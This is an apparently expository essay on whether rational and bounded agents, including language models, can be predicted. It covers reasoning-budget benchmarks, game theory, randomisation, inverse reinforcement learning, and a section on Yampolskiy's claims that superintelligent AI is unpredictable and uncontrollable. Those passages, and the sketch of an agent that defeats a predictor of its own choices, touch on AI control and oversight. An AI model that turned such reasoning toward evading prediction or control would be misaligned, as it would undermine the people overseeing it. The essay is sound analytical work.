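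Comparing effort settings shows more directly whether extra thinking is worthwhile. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) found that beyond a moderate setting, token use usually grew much faster than accuracy. Raising GPT-5.2 from medium to its highest setting improved its score on competition mathematics by 2.3 percentage points but lowered its coding score by 0.5. Raising DeepSeek V4 Pro from high to maximum added 2.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, but lowered its score on graduate-level science by 1.7. The losses are less well established than the diminishing returns. The science test has only 198 questions, so the drop amounts to three or four answers and could be chance.

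### Six problems and one budget

A model that gets a separate budget for each problem never has to give up one problem to work on another. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how models choose between problems by giving them contests of six problems with one shared budget. There are 50 contests each in olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. Each contest has three problems that usually take little output to solve, two that take more and one that takes a lot. The budget limits tokens in the version where the model can only write text, and actions in the version where it can run commands and code. In both versions, the budget is 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit.

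Wang and colleagues also ran each problem on its own, five times at each of several budget levels. From these runs they calculated which division of the contest budget would have produced the most correct answers. The table compares the actual scores with the scores under this best division, averaged over the three subjects.

| Model | Text only, 20% budget | Text only, 80% | With tools, 20% | With tools, 80% |
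|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0 of a possible 3.7 | 3.3 of 4.8 | 3.8 of 5.1 | 4.2 of 5.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.6 of 3.6 | 3.9 of 5.0 | 4.0 of 4.4 | 4.8 of 5.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.4 of 2.8 | 2.0 of 3.3 | 3.4 of 4.3 | 4.1 of 5.1 |
| Hy-3 | 1.7 of 2.9 | 3.3 of 4.2 | 1.3 of 3.2 | 1.2 of 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.6 of 1.5 | 2.2 of 2.9 | 2.5 of 4.0 | 4.6 of 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 of 3.1 | 3.1 of 4.2 | 3.5 of 4.0 | 4.8 of 5.1 |

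The rows can't be used to rank the models, because each model's budget was based on its own usual behavior. Taking the subjects separately gives 72 comparisons. The best division won 71 and tied one, which was Claude Opus 4.8 on mathematics with tools and a 20% budget.

The models' mistakes are somewhat smaller than these gaps suggest. The best division is chosen with hindsight, and with only five runs per level it also benefits from lucky successes, so even perfect metareasoning would have left a gap. An equal split is a fairer comparison because it needs no knowledge of the problems. In the text-only version with the 80% budget, it would have beaten at least three of the six models, though this estimate also favors the split by counting a problem as solved if any recorded attempt succeeded within its share. The longer prompt explains little of the gap, since the success rate of two of the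 models fell by just 1.1 percentage points on average when they saw all six problems but had to solve only one.

The models favoured the first problem. In the text-only version, all six models were less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both budgets, although the order was random. With the 20% budget, the first problem took up between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output that could be traced to a problem, while an equal share would have been about 17%.

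With tools, a model could see how much budget remained and change its plan. Four of the models made a substantial change in response to new evidence in 38.5% to 63.4% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never did. Models also missed problems they would have solved if they had divided the budget in the best way. With the 20% budget, the most common reason for most models was that they had used the budget on other problems. With the 80% budget, the most common reason was usually that the model stopped after partial progress, which accounted for 67% of these misses for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 55% for GPT-5.5. The same model could therefore think too long about one problem and too little about another.

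Wang and colleagues then had three models, with tools and the 20% budget, follow a fixed rule of looking briefly at every problem before taking a second step on any. Programming scores rose for all three, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's going from 2.60 to 4.10, but Hy-3's score on abstract reasoning fell from 1.22 to 0.48. Their explanation fits the value of computation. A model can test a piece of code to learn whether more work is likely to help, but it uses up budget and learns little from a quick look at an abstract puzzle.

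### Points, prices and plans

Every problem in R³-Bench is worth one point. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also varied the points, using mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions under one token budget. It tested five smaller open models and two versions of DeepSeek-V4. The models mostly worked through the questions in order, and the points had almost no effect. The correlation between a question's points and the number of tokens spent on it was between 0 and 0.11. When easy questions were worth the most, putting the hard ones first cut the scores of the two DeepSeek-V4 models by 16 to 19 percentage points on average.

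When told to plan their budget, the five smaller models made a serious attempt at 54% of the questions in the 20-question exams instead of 40%, but they still didn't favour the valuable ones.

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested 20 models in 30 configurations. Before starting, each model had to commit to a complete plan that put the problems in order and set a number of tokens for each. The total limit was half the tokens that the problems had taken before. On a scale where a random order scores 0 and the best possible plan scores 1, the models averaged 0.10 when only the total limit was enforced and −0.60 when their limits for each problem were enforced too. Replacing the models' allocations with each problem's measured token use plus 20% recovered 89% of the difference, so much of the trouble lay in predicting how many tokens each problem would need.

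The −0.60 makes the planning look worse than it was. An allocation that falls one token short earns nothing, even though a second attempt at the same problem might have used fewer tokens. The random order used for comparison also doesn't have to specify allocations. But these objections don't explain why an equal split of the same budget over the same problems recovered 57% of the difference.

### Teaching models when to stop

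Training can put a price on thought directly. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a chain of reasoning with:

log P(correct answer with the reasoning) − log P(correct answer without it) − γ × number of tokens

If γ is 0.001, raising the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80% justifies up to 1,386 tokens of reasoning, while raising it from 90% to 99% justifies only 95. Models trained this way wrote shorter chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems.

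*ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extends training to several problems that share one budget. Its models learn to predict how much computation each problem will take and to skip problems not worth attempting. In mathematics, this raised scores by up to 417% over the strongest alternative built on the same model. Language models therefore seem to allocate computation poorly at least partly because of gaps in their training, rather than a fixed limit.

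Other methods control when the model stops reasoning without changing the model itself. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) distinguishes token caps set before the model starts from methods that decide during the reasoning whether to stop, for instance by checking how confident the model is in a trial answer. *MetaCtrl* (2026) uses a separate controller that can continue, redirect or end the reasoning. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) chooses a budget from the model's internal state before it produces any tokens. In a task that involves marking objects in video, this saved 60% of the tokens and kept about 96% of the quality of always thinking at length. A result on one specialised task doesn't show that the method would work for a general agent.

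Better metareasoning does not necessarily reduce the amount of thinking. The agent in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) explicitly chooses what work to do next. It beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three frontier models. It also used more of its budget, so some of the improvement may come from extra work rather than better choices.

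### Varying effort in a deployed agent

An agent's running cost varies with how long it thinks. Wani and colleagues found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of running a reasoning model. The cost can build up over a long task if the model has to reread its earlier reasoning at each step. If each of ten steps adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 18,000 extra tokens at the tenth step and 90,000 over all ten.

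Delay and answers also vary. In R³-Bench, models in a contest missed problems they had solved when given each one separately, so a test that gives each task its own budget may not show how an agent will perform on a series of tasks that share one. To predict whether the agent will solve the sixth task, an observer would need to know how much of the budget the first five are likely to use.

A fixed cap on tokens makes the maximum cost and delay easier to predict, but it may cut the model off before it reaches an answer. Designers can reduce this risk by having the agent keep a usable answer ready as it works, as an anytime algorithm does. They also need to test the agent with the same cap and workload it will have in use, because changing either can change its answers.

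## Whether rational agents are predictable and irrational ones are not

People often assume that a rational agent is easy to predict, and that an irrational one could do anything. The argument behind this has four steps:

- A rational agent does what is best by its own goals, given its information.
- An observer can work out what that is.
- So an observer can predict a rational agent.
- An agent that is not rational may do something else, so nobody can predict it.

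Economists rely on the first three steps when they forecast an agent's behaviour by studying its situation. But sometimes no single action is best, or the observer can't work out which one is. The last step also doesn't account for agents that make the same mistake every time.

### When no single action is best

In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Bob each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. If the pennies match, Ann wins a dollar from Bob, and otherwise Bob wins a dollar from Ann. If Bob plays heads with probability q, Ann's expected winnings are:

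heads: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

tails: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

If q is above ½, Ann should always play heads. But then Bob should always play tails, which contradicts q being above ½. A q below ½ leads to a similar contradiction, so q must be exactly ½. By the same reasoning, Ann must also play heads half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

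An observer who knows the rules and both players' goals, and knows that both are rational, will still guess each penny correctly only half the time. But the observer can predict the probabilities exactly, and can predict that neither player will win much on average over many rounds.

If Bob plays each side half the time, Ann does equally well with any choice, so rationality alone doesn't force her to randomise. Her only reason to randomise is that Bob could exploit a pattern if he noticed one.

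### Rational players who never learn to predict each other

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, changed the prizes so that neither Ann nor Bob any longer knows how much the other likes each one. If both play heads, Bob buys Ann an ice cream cone, and if both play tails, he buys her a milkshake. If Ann plays heads and Bob plays tails, she buys him a coke, and if she plays tails and he plays heads, she buys him a bag of chips. They play once a day.

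Ann's equilibrium strategy depends on Bob's tastes. Suppose every prize is worth 1 to the winner and costs the buyer 1, except that Bob values the coke at 2. If Ann plays heads with probability p, Bob expects 1 − 2p from heads and 3p − 1 from tails. These are equal only when p = 0.4, so in equilibrium Ann must play heads 40% of the time, and she cannot work this out without knowing how much Bob likes coke.

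Ann and Bob can't both learn to predict each other by watching if each cares only about today's prize and their tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range. Suppose that after ten days Bob forecasts that Ann will play heads with probability 0.127. He will randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to him under that forecast. Only finitely many histories are possible after ten days, and each gives one forecast, so the probability that his tastes make him indifferent under any of them is zero. Bob therefore plays one side for certain, and so does Ann. If both had forecast well, each would know roughly what the other was about to do, and one of them would want to switch, so at least one of them must have made a bad forecast.

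The economist James Jordan used this argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead, under these conditions:

- Two players repeat a game in which one's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, and every Nash equilibrium of the original game gives every action some probability.
- Chance adds a small amount to each payoff once, before play begins, and each player sees only their own payoffs.
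- Both maximise expected payoff given their forecasts, counting later rewards for less, and learn only from the actions they observe.

If the random amounts are small enough, with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other. That player's forecasts of the other's probabilities are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", no matter how long they play or what learning rule they use.

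An earlier theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer shows that players do learn to predict each other if each starts out giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. Foster and Young, following John Nachbar, think this condition is hard to meet in such games. For example, Ann and Bob might each believe that the other is tossing a biased coin, and try to estimate the bias. Each would then respond by choosing one side for certain, so neither would be using a strategy the other had considered possible.

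The theorem is about the players' forecasts of each other, which affect how they play and therefore what their opponents see. An outside observer may predict better. Suppose two players repeatedly play matching pennies, and each assumes the other will keep playing heads as often as before and chooses the best reply. The long-run frequencies of heads and tails then approach the equilibrium, and an observer who knew this rule and both players' preferences could calculate every move, except when a player's two options are exactly tied. The theorem also doesn't cover games in which both players want to be predictable, such as choosing a side of the road to drive on. It refutes the general claim that rational agents can predict each other, but it gives no reason to think that a rational agent that sorts mail would be hard to predict.

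### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

In chess there may be a single best move that the observer can't find. Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play just as well by making those moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this difficulty after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that nobody could write such a story.

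An agent's results can be much easier to predict than its actions. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines visiting an unfamiliar city, where a friend drives him to the airport. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive. To do so, he needs to know that his friend wants to get him there, plans well enough and knows the city.

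This kind of unpredictability differs from randomness. Arbital describes a hypothetical chess player called RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer should expect Deep Blue to play much better. When Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it is probably a strong one that the observer missed, while RandomBlue's surprising moves are probably blunders.

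An agent's results can be predictable even if the agent isn't rational. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* pointed out that almost anyone can predict that an opponent who plays at random will lose, even though nobody can predict its moves. Another reader gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C, which keeps the room near that temperature although nobody can say exactly when the heating will come on.

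If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* applies the chess comparison to AI systems in the real world, arguing that the smarter a system is, the harder its actions are to predict, but the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal. The comparison is a weaker guide outside chess. Everyone knows what counts as winning a chess game, but an observer who is wrong about an AI system's goal will confidently predict the wrong result. The passenger on the way to the airport also can't tell whether his friend will break the speed limit.

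### Predictable mistakes

The table compares several rules for an agent that repeatedly chooses among three options worth 1, 0.8 and 0. The loss is how far the average value of the agent's choices falls below 1. The last column shows how often an observer would guess correctly if they knew the rule and always guessed the most likely option.

| Rule | Average loss | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
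| Always take the best option | 0 | 100% |
| Always take the 0.8 option | 0.20 | 100% |
| Always take the worst option | 1.00 | 100% |
| Softmax choice, β = 20 | 0.004 | 98% |
| Softmax choice, β = 5 | 0.06 | 73% |
| Pick any option with equal probability | 0.40 | 33% |

The agent that always takes the 0.8 option loses more than three times as much as the softmax agent with β = 5, but it is perfectly predictable. Reducing either loss or unpredictability therefore need not reduce the other.

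The common argument is more plausible if the observer knows only which option is best. Such an observer would always guess the 1.0 option, and would be right 73% of the time about the softmax agent and never about the agent with the fixed mistake. The argument also works when comparing softmax agents on the same choice, because a higher β reduces both the loss and the unpredictability.

Even a softmax agent can be almost optimal yet almost unpredictable. Between options worth 1 and 0.99, an agent with β = 5 takes the better one 51% of the time and loses only 0.005 on average. People affected by the choice may still lose a lot from this unpredictability. For example, if two routes take a delivery robot nearly the same time and one goes through a school playground, the people in the playground would want to know which route it will take.

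Human errors can be statistically predictable too. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan's model gives every legal chess move a probability, based on strong chess programs' ratings of the moves and a few numbers that describe the player's skill. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) describes the link between a move's value and its probability as bounded rationality. A more detailed model of this kind is not always safer to rely on. An expanded version described in *stopped watches and data analytics* (2017) fitted the data 5 to 50 times more sharply, but assigned almost zero probability to some moves that players had made.

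### Why a limited agent might randomise

Outside games, a perfectly rational agent never needs to choose at random. The expected utility of a random choice is the average of the expected utilities of the actions it might pick, so it can't exceed the best of them. If one action has an expected utility of 0.60 and another 0.55, tossing a fair coin between them has an expected utility of 0.575, which is worse than taking the first action. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, calls this the Bayesian argument against randomisation. The physicist E. T. Jaynes went further, holding that for every random method there is a non-random one that gets better results from the same data but takes more thought.

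Icard accepts the calculation but gives two reasons why an agent might still randomise. One is that the agent may not have time to think further. A footballer taking a penalty has a fraction of a second to outguess the goalkeeper, and a random choice at least guarantees an even chance of shooting to the side the goalkeeper doesn't pick.

The other reason applies even if thinking takes no time or effort. Suppose an agent watches a long series of coin tosses and has to say whether the coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. Both are equally likely at the start. The agent has just enough memory to store its current guess. Without randomness, the best it can do is guess 99% until it sees a tail, and then guess 90% forever. After 100 tosses it is right 68% of the time, but after 500 it does hardly better than chance, because by then almost any coin of either kind has shown a tail.

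If the agent now randomises, then each time it is guessing 90% and sees a head, it has about a 3% chance of switching back to 99%. A run of heads is then likely to bring it back to the 99% guess. After the first few dozen tosses, it is right about 77% of the time.

The Bayesian argument doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that an agent gains nothing by choosing at random between two fixed rules at the start. The better agent makes a new random choice after each head while it is guessing 90%, and no mixture of fixed rules with the same memory behaves that way. An agent that could count the tails would do better still, without randomising.

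After 500 tosses, the non-random agent gives the same answer, 90%, more than 99% of the time, whichever coin it has, so its answer is easy to predict but gives the user almost no information.

OpenAI's proof in October 2026 that L = BPL, discussed in Aaronson (2026), *Podcast about the Topic*, is consistent with Icard. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve without randomising, using memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. BPL is the corresponding class for programs that may randomise and occasionally err. The theorem implies that randomness does not enlarge this class, but a program that doesn't randomise may need several times as much memory, which an agent that can store only its current guess doesn't have. The corresponding question for polynomial time, whether P = BPP, is still open.

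Pigeons seem to use randomness in a similar way. In an experiment that Icard describes, they got food for pecking two keys so that every sequence of a given length came up equally often. For sequences of one peck, they learned to alternate left and right. For two, they learned to peck left twice, then right twice. For three, the shortest perfect pattern is eight pecks long, and no pigeon learned it. Nearly all instead pecked in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from chance. The food may have encouraged variety in other ways, but the change fits Icard's explanation, which implies that a pigeon with a better memory would have been easier to predict.

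### When predicting a program means running it

An agent that never randomises can still be hard to predict, because working out what it will do may take as much computation as the agent uses. In the most general case, no amount of computation is enough. If a tool could determine whether any program would ever delete a certain file, it could also be used to solve the halting problem, which no program can do. One could take any program that leaves the file alone and add an instruction to delete the file at the end, so that the new program deletes the file only if the original halts. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

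If the agent must act by a deadline, this difficulty disappears, because an observer can run its program in a safe place until the deadline. But there may be no quicker way to predict what it will do. Suppose a tool could always correctly predict an agent's choice between two actions within a minute. Someone could write an agent that uses a copy of the tool to predict its own choice and then does the opposite. As in matching pennies, the agent is trying to mismatch the forecast, and here it would always succeed. An observer could still get the right answer by running the agent for a little more than a minute.

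Many programs do have shortcuts that give the result without running every step. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that someone turns over every minute. We can know that it shows the same side after 100 minutes as at the start without following all 100 turns. We may also be able to predict the broad course of a process even if there is no shortcut for its details.

Running a copy in advance also requires knowing the agent's future inputs. An observer may know the next position a chess program will face, but the web pages an agent will read next week may not exist yet. In that case, the observer can test the agent only on pages it might read.

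### Is advanced AI unpredictable in principle?

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. His proof is that a person who could accurately predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be just as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than any human.

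This is a good argument against predicting everything such a system does by thought alone, but people can still predict some of its decisions. If someone asks a superintelligent system what 2 + 2 is and it wants to answer correctly, anyone can predict its answer. The argument also leaves out tools. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says only that the designer of a superhuman chess program can't predict its exact moves "without machine aid". A beginner with a copy of the program can often predict them by running it. If the beginner and the computer together count as being as smart as the program, then the proof no longer limits what people can predict with computers.

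Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can beat chance and that people can often foresee a system's overall behaviour. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks we could infer a good deal about the world a superintelligence would create from its values. But Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow, because safety requires only that certain things never happen. A chess program that always picks from a correct list of legal moves will never make an illegal one, and its designer can prove this without predicting which moves it will choose.

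Such a proof is much harder to give for an agent acting in the real world. Nobody has a complete list of harmful actions, and Yampolskiy points out that most routes to a desirable result have bad side effects. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that people can fully verify a fixed program for noughts and crosses, but he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. His arguments show that people can't rely on foreseeing every action of such a system. How much they can foresee of a less extreme system's behaviour depends on the system and on what they know about it.

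### What an observer needs to know

To predict an agent's actions, an observer needs to know about its goals, beliefs, limits and randomness. The chess player choosing between a sacrifice and a quiet move illustrates all four.

If the player is rational, she makes the sacrifice when she wants as many points as possible and the quiet move when she wants only first prize. An observer who thinks these two goals are equally likely can predict her move no better than by tossing a coin, even though she has no doubt about which move to make.

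The player's beliefs matter as much. Suppose she wants points but thinks the sacrifice will win 44% of the time instead of the true 50%, and draw 20% as before. She then values it at 0.54 points, just less than the quiet move's 0.55, so she makes the quiet move. An observer who knew the true odds but not her estimate would wrongly predict the sacrifice.

Her limits determine whether she acts on her goals and beliefs. If she is short of time, she may never notice the sacrifice, so to predict her move the observer has to know how far ahead she looks and which moves she considers first. Researchers who try to predict opponents face the same problem. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that existing methods often need restrictive assumptions about the agent.

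If the player also chooses partly at random, an observer who knows everything else about her still can't predict every choice. For the softmax agent with β = 5 and options worth 1, 0.8 and 0, the observer's best possible accuracy is 73%. With software, an observer can sometimes do better by finding out in advance which random numbers the program will use.

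## Predicting an agent in a new situation from what it has done

An observer who knew an agent's goals, beliefs, limits and randomness could predict it well, but often the observer has only a record of what the agent has done. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far such a record allows an observer to predict the agent's choices in a situation it has not met before. Their basic assumptions mostly favour the observer:

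- The agent acts as if it had an internal causal model, meaning a set of equations for how each thing in its world results from other things and from hidden factors.
- It always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that model.
- In the training environment, the model gives the right probabilities for the results of every action. Bellot and colleagues call this grounding.
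- The observer has seen the results of every action there, and knows how much utility each result brings.

Even then, the record may leave the agent's next choice completely open.

### A second drug

A medical agent chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease, and its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is healthy in 40% of patients. In training, 40% of patients recover on treatment 0 and 60% on treatment 1. Doctors want to use the agent for patients who also take a drug that gives all of them healthy blood pressure.

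The table shows two internal models the agent might have. Both divide patients into five equally common types, which the observer can't see.

| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | Treatments that work in training | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | 1 only | 1 only | 1 only |
| 2 | Unhealthy | 1 only | Neither | 0 only |
| 3 | Unhealthy | 0 only | 1 only | 0 only |
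| 4 | Healthy | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Unhealthy | Neither | 1 only | 0 only |

The models make the same predictions for every patient in training, so an agent would have behaved the same way there with either one. With the drug, model A predicts that 20% will recover on treatment 0 and 80% on treatment 1. Model B predicts 80% on treatment 0 and 40% on treatment 1. The agent's preference gap (the expected utility of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0) is +0.6 under model A and −0.4 under model B, so the agent prefers treatment 1 under model A and treatment 0 under model B.

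Other models also fit the record, but the record limits how large or small the gap can be. Of every 100 patients, 40 have healthy blood pressure anyway. All 40 recover on treatment 1, and 20 of them on treatment 0. The record doesn't show how the other 60 would respond with healthy blood pressure. With the drug, 40 to 100 patients might recover on treatment 1, and 20 to 80 on treatment 0. The gap can therefore be anywhere from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

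Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two treatments. The medical agent meets neither, because the observer doesn't know which model the agent has.

### When the record is enough

The main theorem covers new situations in which something outside the agent fixes part of its world, as the drug fixes blood pressure. The observer can rule out a decision if another decision beats it even when the observer assumes the worst about the other decision and the best about this one. Otherwise, some internal model that fits the record makes this decision the best, so the observer can't rule it out.

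The test is easier to pass if the new condition was common in training. Suppose a share p of the training patients had healthy blood pressure, and that, as before, all of them recovered on treatment 1 and half on treatment 0. With the drug, treatment 1 is worth at least p, and treatment 0 is worth at most 0.5p + (1 − p). The observer can rule out treatment 0 if

p > 1 − 0.5p, so p > 2/3

At p = 0.8, for example, treatment 1 leads by at least 0.2. If the treatments' success rates differed by only 10 percentage points, p would have to exceed 0.91.

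Records from several environments can also help, because fewer models fit them all. Knowledge of causes can help too. If the observer and the agent know that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, patients on the drug should respond like those whose blood pressure was already healthy. Treatment 1 would then be worth 1 and treatment 0 worth 0.5, and the observer could predict the choice from the original record. Bellot and colleagues show that even partial knowledge of this kind narrows the range.

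Weaker assumptions widen it, as their variations on the medical example show:

| Situation | Possible gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold, and the drug fixes blood pressure | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The agent's probability for any event in training may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The agent pursues a substitute goal, which it achieves in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 to 0.82 |
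| Instead of the drug, the agent faces a new population in which 90% of patients have the blood pressure the drug produces, for unknown reasons | −0.55 to 1 |
| The agent knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what | −1 to 1 |

In the last case the record is useless, however long it is. The fourth row is a cautious estimate, so the true range there may be narrower. All these ranges allow for every model that fits the record, including strange ones. An observer with good reason to think some models more likely than others could still make a useful forecast, but could not guarantee it.

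### What a margin of error costs

So far we have assumed that the agent always takes the better option, however small its lead. Bellot and colleagues extend their theorem to a bounded agent, which reliably rejects an option only if another beats it by more than a margin λ. To predict this agent's choice, the observer must be sure that the lead is greater than λ, rather than just above zero.

Suppose a delivery robot chooses among four routes in a new city, and we can use the record of its past behavior to limit what value its internal model could assign to each route.

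| Route | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value | Guaranteed lead of the canal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal | 0.80 | 0.90 | – |
| Park | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Market | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Tunnel | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If λ = 0, the observer can predict that the robot will take the canal route. If λ = 0.1, it may take either the canal route or the park route. If λ = 0.3, the market route is also possible, and if λ = 0.6, the observer can't rule out any route.

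More evidence can make up for a larger margin, up to a point. In the medical example, the share of training patients with healthy blood pressure must now exceed (1 + λ)/1.5. For λ = 0.25 that is 83%, up from 67% for a perfectly rational agent. Once λ reaches 0.5, no amount of evidence is enough, because the treatments' success rates differ by only 0.5.

This is the most exact account so far of how departing from perfect rationality makes an agent less predictable. Raising λ never removes an action from the list of possible actions, and it often adds some. But the result assumes that the observer knows nothing about how the agent chooses among options within the margin, so it understates how predictable an agent is when it always makes the same known mistake.

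The margin also doesn't fit softmax choice exactly, because a softmax agent has some chance of taking any option. An observer therefore can't rule any option out, but can still bound the odds. An option worse than the best by λ is exp(−βλ) times as likely as the best, so with β = 5 and λ = 0.6 the agent takes it about a twentieth as often.

### Goals and mistakes

The observer of the medical agent knew the agent's goal. If the goal is unknown too, the observer has to infer it from behaviour, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. A poor choice may then mean that the agent has an unexpected goal, or that it has the expected goal and made a mistake.

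Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle which. They describe an agent by its goal R and its planner p, the rule that turns a goal into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all the agent's biases and limits. For any planner there is an exact opposite, −p, which does for each goal what p would do for the reverse of that goal:

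(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Give this opposite planner the opposite goal, and the two reversals cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Two chess players could make the same move in every position even if one wants to win and plays well, while the other wants to lose but is so bad at choosing losing moves that he always picks the first player's moves. Watching more games would never show which player has which goal. Any agent's behavior could also be explained by saying that it has no goal and follows fixed rules, or that its only goal is to do exactly what it does.

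Choosing the simplest explanation probably would not lead to the one most people would accept. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only a few symbols, so the explanation that the player wants to lose is about as simple as the explanation that the player wants to win. The explanation with no goal is simpler still, because it does little more than describe the behaviour, and every other explanation must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify the agent's particular biases. For example, an irrelevant number can influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate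 than for wine.

The result doesn't prevent an observer from predicting the agent as it is now, since it assumes the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state of its environment. The goal matters for prediction when the planner changes, for instance when a developer fixes a bug or gives the agent more time to think. With a better planner, the player who wants to win plays stronger chess, while the one who wants to lose starts losing. The goal also matters to anyone who tries to help the agent. If any goal might be the true one, then whatever the helper does, the loss under some goal is at least half the largest possible loss.

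To choose among explanations, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as a view about which goals are likely or what counts as a mistake. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. Developers also have evidence beyond behaviour, because they know how they trained the agent. A program rewarded for winning at chess is very unlikely to be trying to lose and failing, though it could have learned a different goal that coincided with winning during training.

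### Assuming the wrong kind of mistake

An observer inferring an agent's goals usually assumes that the agent either is perfectly rational or follows softmax choice. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that an observer who assumes perfect rationality has no guarantee of inferring the right goal, even with unlimited data, if the agent departs from perfect rationality in any way.

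Softmax choice is a much safer assumption. Even if the agent doesn't choose this way, the observer will correctly infer which behaviour would be best for the agent, provided that the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If the agent does follow softmax choice but the observer has the wrong value of β, the observer will still rank all possible ways of behaving in the right order.

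Under either assumption, an observer can still predict wrongly if they are mistaken about the effects of actions or about how steeply the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose an agent takes a prize worth 0.5 now instead of one worth 1 after ten steps, because each step of delay reduces a prize's value to it by 10%. An observer who thinks the reduction is only 1% per step will conclude that the near prize is worth at least 90% as much to the agent as the far one. If the agent could later have either prize immediately, the observer might wrongly predict that it would choose the one worth 0.5.

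In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount rate may not lead to nearly correct goals, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. They measure the distance between two goals on a scale from 0, where the goals rank all ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated goals are about 0.5 apart, and the inferred goal can be that far from the true one however small the error in the discount rate. A tiny error in how often the agent seems to take each action can produce a distance close to 1.

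Near-ties show how this can happen. With β = 5, a softmax agent chooses an option worth 0.501 over one worth 0.499 50.25% of the time. An observer who estimates the frequency at 49.75% will infer the opposite preference. This error hardly affects forecasts of the same agent, but it would lead to the wrong prediction for a more rational agent with the same goal. The theorems also concern the worst case, where a single awkward pair of goals is enough for the guarantee to fail. An observer who can rule out such goals in advance may do much better.

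### Mistakes that reveal a goal

Imperfect behaviour can also reveal more about an agent's preferences than perfect behaviour. A perfectly rational agent that prefers A to B always takes A, however slight its preference. With a softmax agent, an observer who knows β can work out how strong the preference is. If β = 5 and the agent takes A 73% of the time, A is worth about 0.2 more to it than B. If it takes A 95% of the time, the difference is about 0.6.

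Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect with systematic mistakes. They simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible sets of preferences about things like speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the preferences. A driver who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and merged otherwise. An observer who knew how far ahead the driver planned started by giving the true preferences a 25% probability. The typical probability rose to about 50% when the observer watched the three-step driver, and stayed at about 25% when the observer watched the seven-step driver.

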